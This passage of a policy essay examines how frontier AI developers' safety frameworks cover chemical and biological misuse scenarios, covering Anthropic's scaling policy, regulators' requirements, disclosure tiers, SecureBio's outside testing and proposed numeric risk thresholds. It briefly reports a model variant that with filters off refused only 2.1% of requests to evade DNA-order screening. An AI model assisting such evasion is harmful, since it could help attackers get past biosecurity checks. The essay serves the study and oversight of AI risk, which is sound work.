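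Anthropic's 34% score is for its whole policy, including governance and safeguards, not specifically for its commitment on untested threat models. The risk identification scores are more relevant to coverage. The median was 16%, and a policy combining the best practices would have scored 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies focus on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons.

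Stelling and colleagues also criticise subjective terms such as "severe" and "acceptable", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. "Compelling" and "substantial" have the same weakness. The scores measure which commitments a policy contains, not how good those commitments are or whether the company follows them.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (2026), requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. The report must specify the relevant threat models and give the company's criteria for choosing them. The required contents do not include an argument that the untested threat models carry little risk.

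The current policy does recommend something similar for the whole industry. Once models can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. A complete argument would also have to address untested routes.

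Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an explicit claim about coverage under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", but the claim is part of the company's argument about misaligned AI systems, not its assessment of weapons.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes Risk Reports as a source of transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would also rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep. That is a reasonable defence of dropping a requirement that may have been impossible to meet in full. But the old wording obliged Anthropic to explain why its omissions were acceptable, and a list of selection criteria may not do that.

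### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess CBRN misuse, among other risks. Their scenarios should be appropriate in number and detail for each risk, but the Code sets no minimum number.

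California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law may discourage precise promises, because a developer that commits to testing particular scenarios is easier to hold to account than one that promises "appropriate" coverage.

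Raman and colleagues recommend that regulators work with academics, companies and affected communities to list the risks as exhaustively as possible, then rank them by likelihood and impact. A shared list would make it easier to compare developers' coverage, though it could still omit a route to misuse that no one had thought of.

### Gaps in what developers report

Some evaluators state what they did not test. The July 2025 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* names three biological capabilities it did not assess, and in its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic acknowledged the lack of chemical tests.

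Model reports often give too little detail even about the tests developers ran. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Each count covers a single test, so a developer could meet every criterion for its biology tests and still publish nothing about chemical weapons.

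Epoch AI examined eight companies in June 2025 and found larger differences between them. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

Epoch AI also gives an example of a result that readers could not interpret. In Anthropic's trial on acquiring biological weapons, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell what result would have crossed the threshold.

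### Why detailed threat models stay private

Developers have good reason to withhold some information, because attackers could use a detailed account of how a model might help them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure.

| Tier | Audience | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations |
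| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

Outsiders need the threat models in the second tier to judge coverage. Under this scheme, a developer can publicly report that biologists used a model to write laboratory protocols and made serious errors, without revealing which attackers and routes it considered or dismissed. For threats that could do the most harm, the Forum recommends keeping fully specified threat models mostly private even from trusted networks, so outsiders are least able to spot missing scenarios for these threats.

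Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and there may be less to withhold if the tests found no dangerous ability. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This distinction makes sense for coverage because untested scenarios can undermine a claim of inability but not a demonstrated success. However, a published threat model might help an attacker who plans to use a different AI model.

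The Bacterial Biothreat Schema withholds less. It lists its categories and elements and gives the number of tasks in each category, with only the full task list restricted. Outsiders can use the published counts to see that a benchmark has no questions in a category, but not to check whether the experts forgot an important task.

Epoch AI points out that developers often leave out details that seem important but harmless, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial, so concern about misuse does not explain every omission. It adds that companies may have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because evidence of a dangerous capability can require them to add safeguards.

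Anthropic now commits to acknowledging each redaction in its public Risk Reports and aims to give a brief reason. The permitted reasons include legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and public safety. Readers can then at least distinguish material the company withheld from analysis it never mentioned.

### What outside testers can see

An outside tester can examine versions of a model that the public never receives. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two versions for only one week in April 2026, with biological filtering turned off.

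The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards:

- Variants with full production safeguards showed what users would receive.
- Variants without the system's biological filters showed whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests.
- An unreleased variant without either kind of biological safeguard showed what the model could do when nothing held it back.

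These differences let SecureBio find a problem that testing only the finished product would have missed. With the filters off, the first variant refused just 2.1% of requests to help evade checks on DNA orders, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The production safeguards blocked all the requests throughout, but the model's own refusals matter if someone gets past the filters or has permission to use the model without them.

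The assessment combined knowledge tests, agent tasks, a refusal test and questioning by virologists. In one agent task, the model had to reproduce published biological AI tools from scientific papers, a kind of work that many question sets leave out. The variant without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published baseline.

SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio also follows published principles that expand on an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent assessments. This independence makes the results more trustworthy, but they still cover only biology.

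### Precaution when the risk can't be ruled out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model would significantly help novices obtain and use CBRN weapons. But it concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and applied its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards against misuse and theft by non-state attackers. It described the decision as precautionary and provisional.

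The decision followed from the rule in version 2.2 that Anthropic must treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. In the policy, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. During that period, missing evidence would lead to more protection.

Epoch AI judged Anthropic's precaution largely justified, even though it did not consider existing tests strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Models had reached or approached the maximum score on most public benchmarks. Low scores would have been reassuring, but the scores models did get were hard to interpret because the questions left out much of the practical work.

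Those tests also did not settle sceptics' objections that novices lack laboratory skill and suitable facilities. Epoch AI considers both objections valid, but thinks the one about skill may be overstated and notes that many people already have access to laboratories. The available results therefore could not show whether the risk was negligible or serious.

Applying safeguards as a precaution reduces the harm from a coverage gap at one threshold, but the developer faces the same problem at the next. After applying ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had to confirm that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. The CBRN threshold for ASL-4 concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, which evaluators find harder to represent than novices. Anthropic also could not apply the ASL-4 safeguards as another precaution, because it had not yet specified them in detail.

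The safeguards also have to cover untested scenarios. A filter that recognises only questions about viruses would offer little protection against a chemical attack that evaluators had overlooked. For this reason, Anthropic required itself to make a second compelling case that it had sufficiently mapped the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the deployed system.

If any missing scenario triggered every safeguard, the rule would apply to all models, dangerous or harmless. Anthropic's policy avoided this with the word "substantial", but the company had to judge how much risk was substantial.

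### Raman's 25-point threshold

Raman and colleagues offer a more definite rule. They regard a model as an intolerable risk if it provides any of the following at any relevant stage of a CBRN attack:

- an increase of at least 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success;
- an increase of at least 25 points, on a 100-point scale, in the accuracy, completeness or another important quality of an attack plan;
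- for other measures, enough help to take a non-expert halfway to expert performance, provided the increase is at least 10 points.

They place these limits at a "substantial" level of help, below the "severe" level at which a non-expert would match an expert. The gap is a safety margin for errors in measuring capability and for improvements that users make after release. It matters most for open-weight models, which users can train further. Raman and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and say that evaluators should account for the different starting points of novices and experts.

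The table applies the 25-point limit to published results and to one assumption from GovAI's estimate of the risk from lone attackers. Treating the trial tasks as attack stages is a simplification.

| Result or assumption | Without a model | With a model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based tasks | about 5% | about 17% | about 12 points |
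| Anthropic, protocol trial with Mythos Preview | about 37% | about 64% | about 27 points |
| GovAI, science graduates able to make a virus | 1% | 11% | 10 points |

Only Anthropic's protocol trial exceeds the limit, and only six people in that trial worked without a model. Anthropic used a different threshold, based on critical errors, and Mythos Preview did not reach it. The same trial could therefore count as alarming or reassuring, depending on which threshold the developer chose.

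GovAI's assumed increase of 10 points falls below 25 points, even though it contributes to a roughly sevenfold rise in the estimated annual chance of an epidemic. It just meets the third test, which requires closing half the gap between the graduates and biologists with laboratory PhDs. GovAI assumes that 20% of these biologists could make a virus without AI, compared with 1% of the graduates, so half the gap is 9.5 points. Developers can't apply the rule consistently unless they decide in advance which measure to use.

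Testing each stage separately can also miss a combined effect. Suppose an attack has six independent stages, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%. Each 20-point gain is below the 25-point limit, but the chance of completing all six stages rises more than sevenfold, from about 1.6% to 11.8%. Separate tests can overstate risk too, since a 30-point gain at one stage exceeds the limit but would add little risk if the attacker still had almost no chance of completing another.

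The rule can also produce false alarms in small trials. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a stage without a model and 20% succeed with one. With 20 people in each group, the observed increase would still reach 25 points about 13% of the time. Across six separate trials of this size, one for each stage, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 57%. Groups of 200 would almost eliminate false alarms but would require ten times as many participants. Large trials therefore become more necessary as coverage broadens, because each added stage raises the chance of a false alarm.

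### Stricter thresholds for narrower assessments

Raman and colleagues repeat 2024 advice from Koessler and colleagues to compensate for narrow coverage with a stricter threshold. Koessler and colleagues also recommend a stricter threshold when the assessment considers a shorter period, since a risk has less time to materialise.

A risk budget shows why this makes sense. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1% annual chance of catastrophe from all CBRN misuse of a model. If the assessed scenarios account for half of the total risk, their combined risk should not exceed 0.5%, and if they account for 90%, the limit is 0.9%. The number of scenarios matters less than their share of the risk, so a developer that tests three major threats could justify a looser limit than one that tests ten minor ones.

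To calculate the limit, however, the developer needs to know what share of the risk it hasn't assessed. It could ask experts for an estimate, but they might overlook the same routes as the people who chose the tests. A regulator could instead lower the limit by a cautious fixed amount when an assessment is narrow. This would be easier to enforce, but the amount might have little to do with how much risk was left unassessed.

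The method also works better for estimates of risk than for capability scores. If a developer tests only biological weapons, a model that fails every biology question will pass however low the developer sets the permitted score, even if the model could help with a chemical weapon. A stricter threshold gives more protection when abilities in the tested and untested areas rise together, but little when they are unrelated.

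### Cost and outside checks

Broad testing is expensive, especially in a laboratory. Epoch AI accepts that repeating laboratory trials for every release may be too expensive and, like METR, suggests running them about every six months. Developers would then have to rely on older results from trials with human participants for some new models.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also reduced the work of evaluation by requiring a comprehensive assessment only if a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, or after six months of improvements in techniques for getting more out of the company's models. Anthropic could justify some omissions by argument, which would take less work than testing every threat model. But a scenario missing from one comprehensive assessment could remain untested through several smaller model updates.

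Cost is a stronger objection for small developers. Anthropic suggests that one risk analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that governments should spare smaller companies unnecessary work. But any omission in a shared analysis would carry over to every model that relies on it.

Verification may be a harder problem than cost. Raman and colleagues say thresholds should be specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A 25-point limit comes closer to meeting that standard than a "compelling case", provided evaluators agree on the measure and the stage. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

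Anthropic now provides for outside review of its reasoning. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted Risk Report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence, analysis and redactions. They cannot have a financial interest in the company. The review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

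That condition concerns AI research rather than weapons, so heavy redaction of a weapons assessment does not by itself make a review compulsory. When a review happens, reviewers can examine threat models the public can't see and challenge the company's reasons for leaving others out.
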